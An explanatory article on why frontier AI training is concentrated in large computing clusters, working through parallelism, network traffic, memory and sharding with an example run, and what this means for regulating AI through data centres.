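# Why frontier AI training is concentrated in large computing clusters, and what that lets regulators do

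## What a training cluster is, and why regulators care about its size

A training cluster is a set of specialised processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, connected so that they can jointly train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developers of the strongest models, usually called frontier models, put tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips on a single site, a data centre campus that may have several buildings. Such a campus costs billions of dollars and can draw as much electricity as a city. It is hard to hide, and many proposals for regulating AI rely on this. These proposals are part of compute governance, the attempt to govern AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Whether such rules work depends on whether the chips must be in one place or developers put them together only because it is cheaper and more convenient.

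### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. These results, one number per parameter, form the gradient. The software subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, which makes the model slightly better, then begins the next step with a new batch. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a developer cannot speed up a run by doing steps 500 and 501 at the same time and can only divide the work within each step.

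For this purpose the cluster holds several replicas, each a full copy of the model. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers split each replica's numbers across many chips, which they call sharding. In the 100,000-GPU system that Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe from their work at Meta, a single replica takes thousands of GPUs. The software gives every replica its own share of the batch, and every replica computes a gradient from that share alone. Next, the chips that hold the same piece of the model in different replicas add up their gradients and each receives the total, an exchange known as an all-reduce. Finally every replica applies the same total to its own copy. In the simplest form of the update, with M replicas,

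$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_M}{M}$$

where θ stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_M for the replicas' gradients, and η for a small number that sets the size of the correction. Suppose that for some parameter one replica computes 0.2 and another 0.4. Both then subtract the same multiple of 0.3, and the two copies stay identical. Rounding aside, the result is what a single enormous chip would have produced from the whole batch, which is the great attraction of the method.

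The drawback is that the sum is incomplete until the last gradient arrives. No step can finish before every participant has finished, as *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes. An ordinary step in Meta's system takes about 20 seconds. If one chip needs 30 seconds for its part, the step takes 30 seconds and all the other chips sit idle for ten. Because the chips work in lockstep and draw far less power while exchanging results than while computing, the whole cluster's power use swings. A large cluster may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings.

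A failed chip does more damage than a slow one. Its piece of the model is lost, and in most systems every chip must then go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Checkpoints usually sit in durable storage (disks or flash drives that keep data without power), though some systems also keep an in-memory copy on other chips or servers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives a cluster's average time between failures as that of one chip divided by the number of chips, so doubling the number of chips doubles the failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and in their experiments a restart at that size took up to ten minutes. A ten-minute restart would leave eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. Engineers call the share of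 a cluster's time that produces lasting progress its goodput.

### An example run

A hypothetical training run helps in judging how tightly these factors tie training to one place. The model has 1 trillion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them on every piece of text. It is trained on 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, with one failure per 50,000 chip-hours.

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster's 100,000 chips have a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 100,000 H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to compare sites with different chips. The usual estimate for a training run is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent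 of peak speed, which is plausible for a well-run cluster, the run would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days without interruptions. But a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half hour, so the operator would face close to 1,700 failures in that time.

The assumed failure rate is realistic. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours in recent training on Meta's Ohio cluster, and later fewer than one per 54,000. Meta's older Llama 3 run, on some 16,000 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes implies a higher rate, one per 30,000 GPU-hours, so the example, if anything, slightly understates how often failures occur.

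The chips in such a cluster are grouped into scale-up domains, often one rack each. Links within a domain are so fast that its chips work almost as one. In Meta's newest racks, a domain has 72 chips. A slower scale-out network joins the domains into a cluster. In the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a message to another rack in the same zone of a building takes seven times as long as one within the rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building 30 times. They consider multiple buildings unavoidable above 100,000 GPUs, so the example run would probably fill more than one building, though still on one site.

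A site is a physical location, while a cluster is a set of computers networked together, and writers draw the boundaries of both differently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems on one contiguous campus. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, groups buildings under a common owner or operator if they are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters are typically in large data centres because communication over distance is inefficient. A legal definition based on the campus would therefore cover different systems from one based on the network.

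### The argument for governing large sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a compact recent statement of the case. Frontier training needs a very large amount of computing, and developers prefer to put the hardware for it in one place. Four engineering reasons lie behind the preference:

- Fast links let every chip send data to the others quickly.
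- Chips can pool their memory.
- Pooled memory softens the effect of a failure, so that the operator needs to save checkpoints less often.
- Staff can repair all the hardware at one location.

The need for fast links is probably a stronger reason than the need for repair crews, because a slow link can delay every step of the run, while a developer can hire a repair crew in a second town.

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because its power consumption and physical footprint are so large that satellite images and monitoring of the power grid will reveal it. Pilz and colleagues put the power use of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster that was the world's largest in March 2025, at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. The example run, with half as many chips of the same kind, would need about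 150 megawatts. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of just over 60 very large sites worldwide, running or under construction, in July 2026. That is few enough for an inspectorate of modest size to visit every one.

A regulator who knows where the sites are can count the chips, send inspectors, require the owners to register the sites and, as a last resort, have the power cut. The law can attach such duties to hardware or to training. A cluster threshold is the hardware size above which an owner must register or report a cluster. The strictest proposal that Rahman considers, a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues, sets it at only 16 H100-equivalents. A training-compute threshold limits or regulates the total FLOP used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models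 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 places transparency duties on developers who train models with more than 10^26. The example run exceeds both thresholds. A training-compute threshold does not legally depend on large sites, but to enforce it an authority has to learn that a run took place, and a large site is one of the few independent signs of a run.

The argument is weak because it relies on developers preferring large clusters, and a developer who wants to escape a rule may accept the drawbacks of training another way. One operator might train a single model across several large sites (multi-site training), or a group might use many small sites joined over the internet (decentralised training). Either could use low-communication methods, in which replicas of the model exchange results rarely instead of at every step. Rahman sets out the case for governing large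 clusters in order to test it against this kind of evasion. For a rule to hold, large sites must be visible, and splitting a run must be expensive, slow, or visible in some other way.

In the broadest treatment of the subject, Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, which are physical objects, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. They name four properties that make computing power governable, some of which depend on large sites more than others. The right-hand column below is an inference from the paper's definitions, not one of its findings.

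| Property | Meaning in Sastry and colleagues | If the chips stood on many small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a large data centre with a heavy power draw | Mostly lost, since a small site resembles any other server room |
| Excludability | A seller or a state can keep physical chips out of someone's hands | Intact at the point of sale, but cutting off a run in progress means acting at many addresses |
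| Quantifiability | Computing power is easy to measure, report and verify | Harder, because someone must find every site and add up the chips |
| Concentrated supply chain | A few firms dominate the design of chips, their fabrication and the most advanced lithography | Unaffected |

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties can help policymakers see who is developing what, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. They don't consider hardware controls sufficient, because some dangerous systems need little computing and better algorithms reduce the amount that a given capability requires. They also warn that these controls carry risks for privacy and the distribution of power. They would therefore govern only industrial-scale computing.

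### Three meanings of concentration

People use "concentration" to describe three facts about AI hardware: many chips are at one site, a few firms own or rent most of the chips, and a few suppliers make nearly all of them.

Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and that the United States hosted about three quarters of the total. These shares are approximate because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The company that owns a cluster is not always the one that uses it. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* therefore estimates use separately for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million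 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a world total for January 2026 that comes from the chips of just five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

A company can own a large share of the world's AI chips without putting them all on one site. Google designs its own chips and is among the largest owners of AI hardware, yet Epoch AI lists more than fifteen Google sites, running or under construction. In Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, the largest of them had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, well under a third as many as the world's largest site. Export controls apply to suppliers and reporting duties for cloud companies apply to owners, so both could work however widely the chips were scattered. A rule that relies on finding and inspecting a large site works only if many chips are in one place. Of the three kinds of concentration, among suppliers, among owners and on single sites,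 only the last results from how training works. It is also far from complete. At the end of March 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's dataset held 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 26 percent. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and doubts that it has missed many bigger ones, but the other 15 million or so H100-equivalents, 150 times the number in the example run, are on sites that are smaller or that the dataset leaves out.

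The largest site by computing capacity is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which the paper puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 would therefore have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or eleven times the example run. The largest site by power is New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws 800 megawatts on average. These site figures are estimates by outsiders and could be off by tens of percent. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a site the size of the example run would have been the world's largest in September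 2024 but now ranks in the middle. The largest site isn't necessarily the largest training cluster, because an operator may divide a campus among many jobs and customers or join several campuses into one cluster. Epoch AI describes joining campuses as uncommon so far and demonstrated only below the frontier scale.

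## Working out how much data the chips must exchange

How far apart the chips in one training run can be depends on the capacity and delay of the links between them. Capacity is the number of bits a link carries per second, and an operator can increase it by laying more fibre. Delay, or latency, is the time even a very short message takes to arrive. Spending more cannot reduce it below a minimum set by distance, because light in glass fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond. A message therefore takes at least 5 ms to travel 1,000 km. Some of the traffic in a training run needs only enough capacity, while other traffic tolerates so little delay that engineers keep it within one server or rack. The amount of each kind depends on how the engineers divide the work among the chips.

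### Four ways to divide the work

A language model consists of layers, and the example run's model is assumed to have 100. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and multiplies it by large tables of parameters (matrices) to produce the list for the next layer. A training step goes through the layers from first to last to make predictions (the forward pass), then from last to first to compute the gradient (the backward pass).

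Data parallelism splits the batch between replicas of the model, which exchange only their gradients. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, works through the example of a small model with 128 million parameters on eight GPUs. The gradients take up 256 MB, as much as the model itself, but the GPUs exchange them only once per step.

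Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across a group of chips. Each chip computes only a partial result from its slice, so the group must sum its activations in an all-reduce before any chip can continue. The standard design needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In Avesani and colleagues' small model, each all-reduce involves about 50 MB, and the chips need one every 1.5 ms in the forward pass and every 3 ms in the backward pass.

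With pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its activations on to the next group. Messages travel only between neighbours, but the last group (or stage) has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Engineers therefore cut the batch into small batches that follow one another through the stages. With N stages and m small batches, a simple schedule leaves each stage idle for this share of the time:

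$$\frac{N-1}{N-1+m}$$

With 16 stages and a single batch, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time. With 64 small batches, they are idle 19 percent of the time, and newer schedules can remove nearly all of the remaining idle time but use more memory. A stage with several small batches can work on one while another is in transit, so pipeline traffic tolerates some delay.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. Because the experts are on different chips, activations in every layer must be sent to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and the results must be sent back. Any chip may need to reach any other, and the destinations change constantly. Nvidia warns in its description of its Vera Rubin platform that such bursts of traffic overwhelm networks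 that connect some chips less directly than others. The example run's model is dense and has no such traffic, but mixture-of-experts designs have become common among large models.

There is no fifth way, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, argue. Engineers can divide a single matrix multiplication along the data or along the matrix. Any further division has to give whole multiplications to different chips, either layer by layer or expert by expert. (Splitting one long text between chips counts as data parallelism with some extra traffic.)

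Each method's traffic grows with the number of parts it creates. Large runs combine the methods because these numbers multiply, so each method can create far fewer parts than there are GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs, arranged as 64 replicas, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 tensor-parallel GPUs. If the model had fitted on one GPU, using 4,096 replicas instead would have made the total gradient traffic 65 times as large.

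| Method | What the chips send | How often | Where engineers usually put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, as large as the model | Once per step | Between replicas, over the scale-out network |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, from one stage to the next | Once per small batch in each pass | Scale-out network, between nearby racks |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations, added up within the group | Four times per layer for each small batch | Inside a scale-up domain |
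| Expert parallelism | Activations, from any chip to any other | To the expert and back in every layer | Inside a scale-up domain, if it is large enough |

### How fast the links are

The split between scale-up domains and the scale-out network follows the same division. Nvidia's figures for NVLink, its scale-up link, count traffic in both directions, so the table below halves them to match scale-out links, which makers quote in one direction. The H100's scale-out speed comes from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), and the figures for Google's TPU 8t come from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

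| Chip | Scale-up link per chip | Chips in a domain | Scale-out link per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.6 Tbit/s | 8 | 0.4 Tbit/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 7.2 Tbit/s | up to 72 | 0.8 Tbit/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 14.4 Tbit/s | up to 72 | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 19.2 Tbit/s | up to 9,600 | 0.4 Tbit/s |

In all three Nvidia generations, the scale-up link is nine times as fast as the scale-out link. Google's is 48 times as fast, or 24 times if its scale-up figure also counts both directions. But a replica of 1,024 chips would fit inside one Google domain, whereas on Nvidia's newest hardware it would take up 15 racks and send part of its traffic over the slower scale-out network. Meta's MTIA 300, one of the company's own accelerators, has a scale-up speed of 6.4 Tbit/s per chip (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026, in *OCP Summit 2026*).

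Connecting all the chips in a very large cluster at full speed is expensive. Patel and Nishball explain that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need four layers of switches, with costly optical parts between the layers. Operators have therefore built clusters as groups of chips called islands, with full speed within each island and less capacity between them. In an older Meta design for 32,000 GPUs, the network between islands was seven times slower than the network within one. Distance raises the price even on a single campus. Optical parts that reach 500 m to 2 km can cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 m, and parts that reach more than 2 km can cost over ten times as much. Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism within an island and data parallelism between islands.

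Google's newer Virgo network links 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one fabric, with 47 petabits per second of bandwidth between its two halves, according to Google Cloud. Earlier TPUs had to use the company's general data centre network for traffic between domains, ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference.

### Traffic between replicas

Suppose that each replica in the example run takes 1,024 chips and that each step lasts 10 seconds. The 100,000 chips then hold 97 replicas, with a few hundred chips to spare. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster processes about 67 million tokens per step, and the whole run takes about 300,000 steps.

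At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients of 1 trillion parameters come to 2 TB. If every replica sent its gradients to the 96 others, it would have to send 192 TB per step. A ring avoids this. Each of the M replicas cuts its gradients into M pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. After almost one circuit every piece is complete on one of the replicas, and a second circuit delivers the totals to all of them. Each replica sends

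$$2 \cdot \frac{M-1}{M} \cdot 2\ \text{TB} \approx 4\ \text{TB}$$

and receives as much. Because the fraction is always close to one, adding replicas hardly changes what each of them has to send.

How long this takes depends on how many links share the load. A chip holds only about a thousandth of the replica's gradients and exchanges them with the chips that hold the same part elsewhere, so the 1,024 chips work side by side:

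- With 1,024 chips each using a 400 Gbit/s link, every chip sends 3.9 GB, and the all-reduce takes 0.08 seconds.
- Over a single 400 Gbit/s link for the whole replica, it takes 80 seconds.
- Over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection, it takes 3.7 days.

The first figure is less than one percent of the step. With the second, the chips would spend eight times as long exchanging gradients as computing them. At 3.7 days per step, the run would last about 3,000 years, so decentralised training needs methods that exchange far less data.

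Switches can reduce the load further by adding up the gradients, so each chip sends its own gradients once and receives the total once. Nvidia says this cuts all-reduce traffic by up to half on its scale-up links. But every replica needs enough network capacity, because they all wait for the slowest transfer.

Delay hardly matters here. If half the replicas were 1,000 km from the other half, a ring joining the two halves would cross the gap at two points, and a piece that goes around it twice would make up to four long trips. Those trips would add at most 20 ms to a 10-second step, or 0.2 percent. Patel and Nishball describe a better procedure for separate islands, in which each island first adds up its own gradients and only the sums travel between islands.

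### Traffic inside a replica

Tensor parallelism is far more demanding. A layer of the example model has 10 billion parameters, which in the usual design means activations of about 30,000 numbers, or 60 kB, per token. Let eight chips share each layer, as in an H100 server. A replica processes 680,000 tokens per step and has 128 such groups of eight. Every token passes through 400 all-reduces (four in each of 100 layers), and in each of them a chip sends 1.75 times the size of the activations, by the same ring formula. Per chip and step, that comes to

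$$\frac{400 \times 1.75 \times 680{,}000 \times 60\ \text{kB}}{128} \approx 220\ \text{GB}$$

or nearly 60 times the chip's share of the gradients. The H100's scale-up link carries this in half a second. Its scale-out link would need 4.5 seconds, almost half the step.

Now stretch one of these groups over 1,000 km. Every all-reduce needs at least one trip across the gap, and the next multiplication cannot start until it is over. For each small batch the waiting comes to at least

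$$100\ \text{layers} \times 4 \times 5\ \text{ms} = 2\ \text{s}$$

If a small batch is one text of 8,192 tokens, the replica's chips need 0.12 seconds to do the arithmetic for it. A step contains 83 such batches. Processing them one after the other would add 166 seconds of waiting to a 10-second step and stretch a 35-day run to about 20 months. With a pipeline of 16 stages, many of these waits would overlap, reducing the extra time to about 12 seconds, but this would still more than double the length of the step.

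More fibre would not shorten this waiting, and the operator would need a lot of fibre anyway. If every replica were split across the gap in this way, about 1,600 TB would have to cross in each direction at every step. If each replica sat entirely on one side, only the summed gradients would have to cross, which is 2 TB each way.

Within a campus, limited network capacity is the main reason to keep tensor parallelism within a rack. Fibre across a campus 2 km wide adds 10 microseconds to an exchange, about as long as an all-reduce takes inside an eight-GPU server by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, though switches along the way add more. Over hundreds of kilometres, the delay alone is prohibitive.

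Distance slows expert parallelism in much the same way. In each layer, a token's activations travel to the expert and back in both the forward and backward passes. That again makes four trips per layer, or 2 seconds of delay for 100 layers.

The boundary between two pipeline stages is the exception, because only 41 GB crosses it in each direction per replica and step, and the stages can work on other small batches while the data travels. An operator could split a replica there and put the halves far apart. There is usually little reason to do so, because the activations for all 97 replicas would add up to 4 TB in each direction, twice the 2 TB that crosses when each site holds whole replicas.

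Apart from these pipeline boundaries, then, traffic inside a replica needs neighbouring chips, while traffic between replicas needs only enough capacity. This weakens the case for relying on large sites. The group that must be together is one replica of 1,024 chips, not the cluster of 100,000. At the cluster's rate of about 1.5 kW per chip it would draw 1.5 megawatts, a hundredth of the whole, and would be much harder to spot. (How few chips can hold a replica is a question of memory.)

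Chip makers already build on the same distinction. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* advertises near-linear scaling to a million chips in a single logical cluster. One Virgo network fabric connects 134,000 chips, so a million-chip cluster would need at least eight fabrics, with looser connections between them.

### How large a run can get before data movement limits it

These figures are all for a fixed number of chips. As a cluster grows, exchanging data becomes harder even on a single site, because each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication but the data it must send and receive does not shrink in proportion. Beyond some size, the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data.

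Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where this happens with a simulator that takes the size of a training run, searches through combinations of parallelism, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. They set the limit of efficient scaling at the point where the chips fall below 80 percent of the speed a single chip can sustain. For dense models on eight-chip H100 servers connected by an InfiniBand network, that point is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 170 times the example run and corresponds to a model of about 15 trillion parameters. An operator can go beyond it by buying more chips and accepting that they will be idle more of the time.

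A second limit is absolute, and it follows from delay. The model assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a widely used rule that the example run also follows. A model with N parameters and a batch of B tokens then takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes through L layers, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, and each of these takes at least a time t, however many chips share the work. The run fits into the available time T only if

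$$\frac{20N}{B} \cdot 4L \cdot t \le T$$

Epoch AI assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and a training time of three months. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding more chips would not make a larger run finish within three months.

Both numbers are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simplified formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, since the limits depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers. They assume that both grow slowly as models grow, and they have little published evidence for either. The 9 microseconds combine a floor of 4.5 that they measured for multiplications on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, with a similar allowance for the network. Their chips also never fail, which makes the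 estimate optimistic. Changing the assumptions moves the efficient limit a long way:

| Assumption | Largest efficient run (dense model) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers of eight, as described | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Scale-up speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batch size grows faster, as Zhang and colleagues measured in 2024 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
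| Batch size grows faster still, as the developer DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

Faster links have probably moved the limit less than their speeds suggest, because arithmetic has also become faster. In the simulation, the A100 reaches 3 × 10^28 FLOP and the H100 does slightly worse, because the H100's links had not kept up with its arithmetic. Rubin continues the trend, with 3.5 times Blackwell's training speed at 4-bit precision but only twice the link speed, by Nvidia's figures.

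Larger scale-up domains probably matter more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that H100s could reach about 10^30 FLOP before delay began to slow them if they had fast links between servers as well as within them. Today's racks of 72 chips and Google's domains of 9,600 are steps in that direction, so 2 × 10^28 is probably too low for current hardware. Some papers still use the old figures, including *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026), which repeats both limits.

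Neither limit prevents anyone from training on one site today. Colossus 2, with roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40 percent of peak speed, which is a sixth of the lower limit. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a single site will be able to reach the lower limit in about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected in 2024 that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a range that includes the lower limit.

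The efficiency of such runs depends largely on batch size. The gradient is an average over the batch, so a larger batch makes it less noisy. Past a certain point, the critical batch size, the gradient is already precise enough, and further tokens in the same step are largely wasted. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that exceeding the critical batch size can even harm training. If researchers find ways to use larger batches, single sites will be able to train larger models. Larger batches would also make it easier to split a run between sites. The gradients are the same size whatever the batch, so doubling the batch halves the gradient traffic per token.

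## Working out how much memory a model needs, and how chips pool it

"Shared memory" has two meanings in debates about training clusters. It can mean that chips pool their capacity to hold a model too large for any one of them, or that they keep copies of each other's data so that the run survives a failure. Rahman's point that shared memory makes a cluster more resilient is about the second meaning. Pooled capacity matters because it determines how few chips can hold a full copy of the model, and therefore how small a site can be and still train it.

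### What the chips have to store

Running a finished model requires storing little more than its parameters, or weights. At 2 bytes each, the example model's weights take 2 TB. Training requires eight times as much memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, and more for the activations.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into corrections. Most developers use one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v). Apart from an adjustment in the early steps, the update is

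$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves further than one whose gradient keeps changing sign. In exchange, the chips must store two extra numbers per parameter for the whole run.

They also store each weight twice. Chips multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, but a 16-bit number has only two or three reliable digits. If a weight is 1 and the correction is 0.0001, rounding gives 1 again and the correction is lost. In mixed-precision training, the chips therefore calculate with 16-bit weights, while the optimiser applies its corrections to a 32-bit master copy. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft, counted the bytes per parameter:

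$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{master copy}} + \underbrace{4}_{m} + \underbrace{4}_{v} = 16$$

The example model, with 1 trillion parameters, needs 16 TB of memory, which is all the memory of 200 H100s with 80 GB each. A rack of 72 GB200 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is too small, with about 13.8 TB. Its successor, Vera Rubin, is now in full production, and the model fits in one rack, which has 20.7 TB according to Nvidia.

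Activations, the results of the forward pass, take up memory because the backward pass uses them. By Rajbhandari and colleagues' rule of thumb, a model produces about 12 numbers per token for each unit of width in each layer. One text of 8,192 tokens would produce 590 GB of activations in the example model. Engineers usually keep only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest during the backward pass, which cuts this to 49 GB but increases the arithmetic by up to a third. Even if a replica kept the inputs for all 83 texts of a step at once, they would take only 4 TB.

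Some memory is always unusable. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with more than 30 percent of memory free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use. With that much waste, the example model would need nearly 300 H100s.

### How sharding works

In ordinary data parallelism, every participant stores all 16 bytes per parameter, although they all store the same numbers. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method, ZeRO, keeps the division of the text but removes the duplicates. Engineers can choose how much to split. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the paper gives these requirements per chip, without activations:

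| What the chips split between them | 64 chips | 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16,000 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Optimiser state | 4,187 GB | 4,011 GB |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 2,218 GB | 2,013 GB |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 250 GB | 15.6 GB |

Splitting everything is known as fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Endgame of FSDP Communication*, call its current version the workhorse for training on hundreds to thousands of GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the sequence for each layer, which with N chips works as follows:

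1. Each chip permanently holds one Nth of the layer's weights, gradients and optimiser state.
2. When the forward pass reaches the layer, the chips send each other their pieces of the weights (an all-gather), so that every chip briefly has the complete layer.
3. Each chip runs the layer on its own text, then deletes the weights that belong to other chips.
4. In the backward pass, the chips gather the weights again and compute their gradients.
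5. They add up the gradients, but each chip receives only the totals for its own piece (a reduce-scatter).
6. Each chip updates its piece of the weights, using its piece of the optimiser state.

An all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so ordinary data parallelism moves the equivalent of the whole model twice per training step. Full sharding moves it three times, which is 50% more traffic. Splitting only the optimiser state and gradients adds no traffic, because the chips exchange updated weights in the all-gather instead of summed gradients.

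Even a 50 percent increase is a lot of data, because full sharding requires every chip to receive the whole model. If the example run used only full sharding, each chip would receive 2 TB three times per step. That would take 120 seconds over an H100's 400 Gbit/s network link, but the whole step should last only 10. Full sharding works well only if each chip has a lot of text to process between exchanges, and in the example run each chip has fewer than 700 tokens per step. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes training software for the PyTorch framework, reports that sharding alone is often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs.

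The temporary copies are also a problem. One layer of the example model has 10 billion parameters, so its weights take 20 GB. Wang and colleagues calculate that on a large cluster, standard FSDP needs about four times the size of a layer's weights while processing that layer in the backward pass. For this layer, that would be about 80 GB, which is the whole memory of an H100.

Large runs therefore combine sharding with the other ways of dividing a model. Suppose eight chips split each layer of the example model and the layers form 16 pipeline stages. Each chip then works on 1/128 of the model, which would need 125 GB of memory. If eight chips with the same part, each working on different text, split the optimiser state between them, each needs 31 GB for weights and gradients and 12 GB for its share of the optimiser state. The total of 43 GB leaves room for activations. This arrangement uses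 8 × 16 × 8 = 1,024 chips, the number assumed for a replica in the example run.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar mixture. DeepSeek's engineers trained the model on 2,048 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages, spread the experts over 64 GPUs and sharded only the optimiser state. Saving memory elsewhere let them avoid tensor parallelism and its heavy traffic. Extra memory per chip can also replace some communication. *K2-V2* (2025) reports gaining speed this way on chips with 141 GB each, and recommends dropping pipeline parallelism when memory is plentiful and the batch is small.

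### Reading another chip's memory, or copying from it

In some systems, a chip can read another chip's memory directly, using the same kind of instruction it uses for its own. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a single range of memory addresses covering 256 TB. In Nvidia's servers, the switches that add up gradients also read them directly from the chips' memories.

Chips in separate servers usually lack such links. Instead, network adapters copy blocks of data from one chip's memory into another's, and software controls which blocks are sent and when. FSDP needs only this copying, so it can pool memory over any network, and the hardware affects only the pool's speed. A Rubin chip reads its own memory at 19.2 TB/s. Counting both directions together, its scale-up link carries 3 TB/s by Nvidia's current specification (Nvidia elsewhere gives 3.6), and its network link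 carries 0.45 TB/s. Even within one rack, a chip therefore works fastest on data in its own memory.

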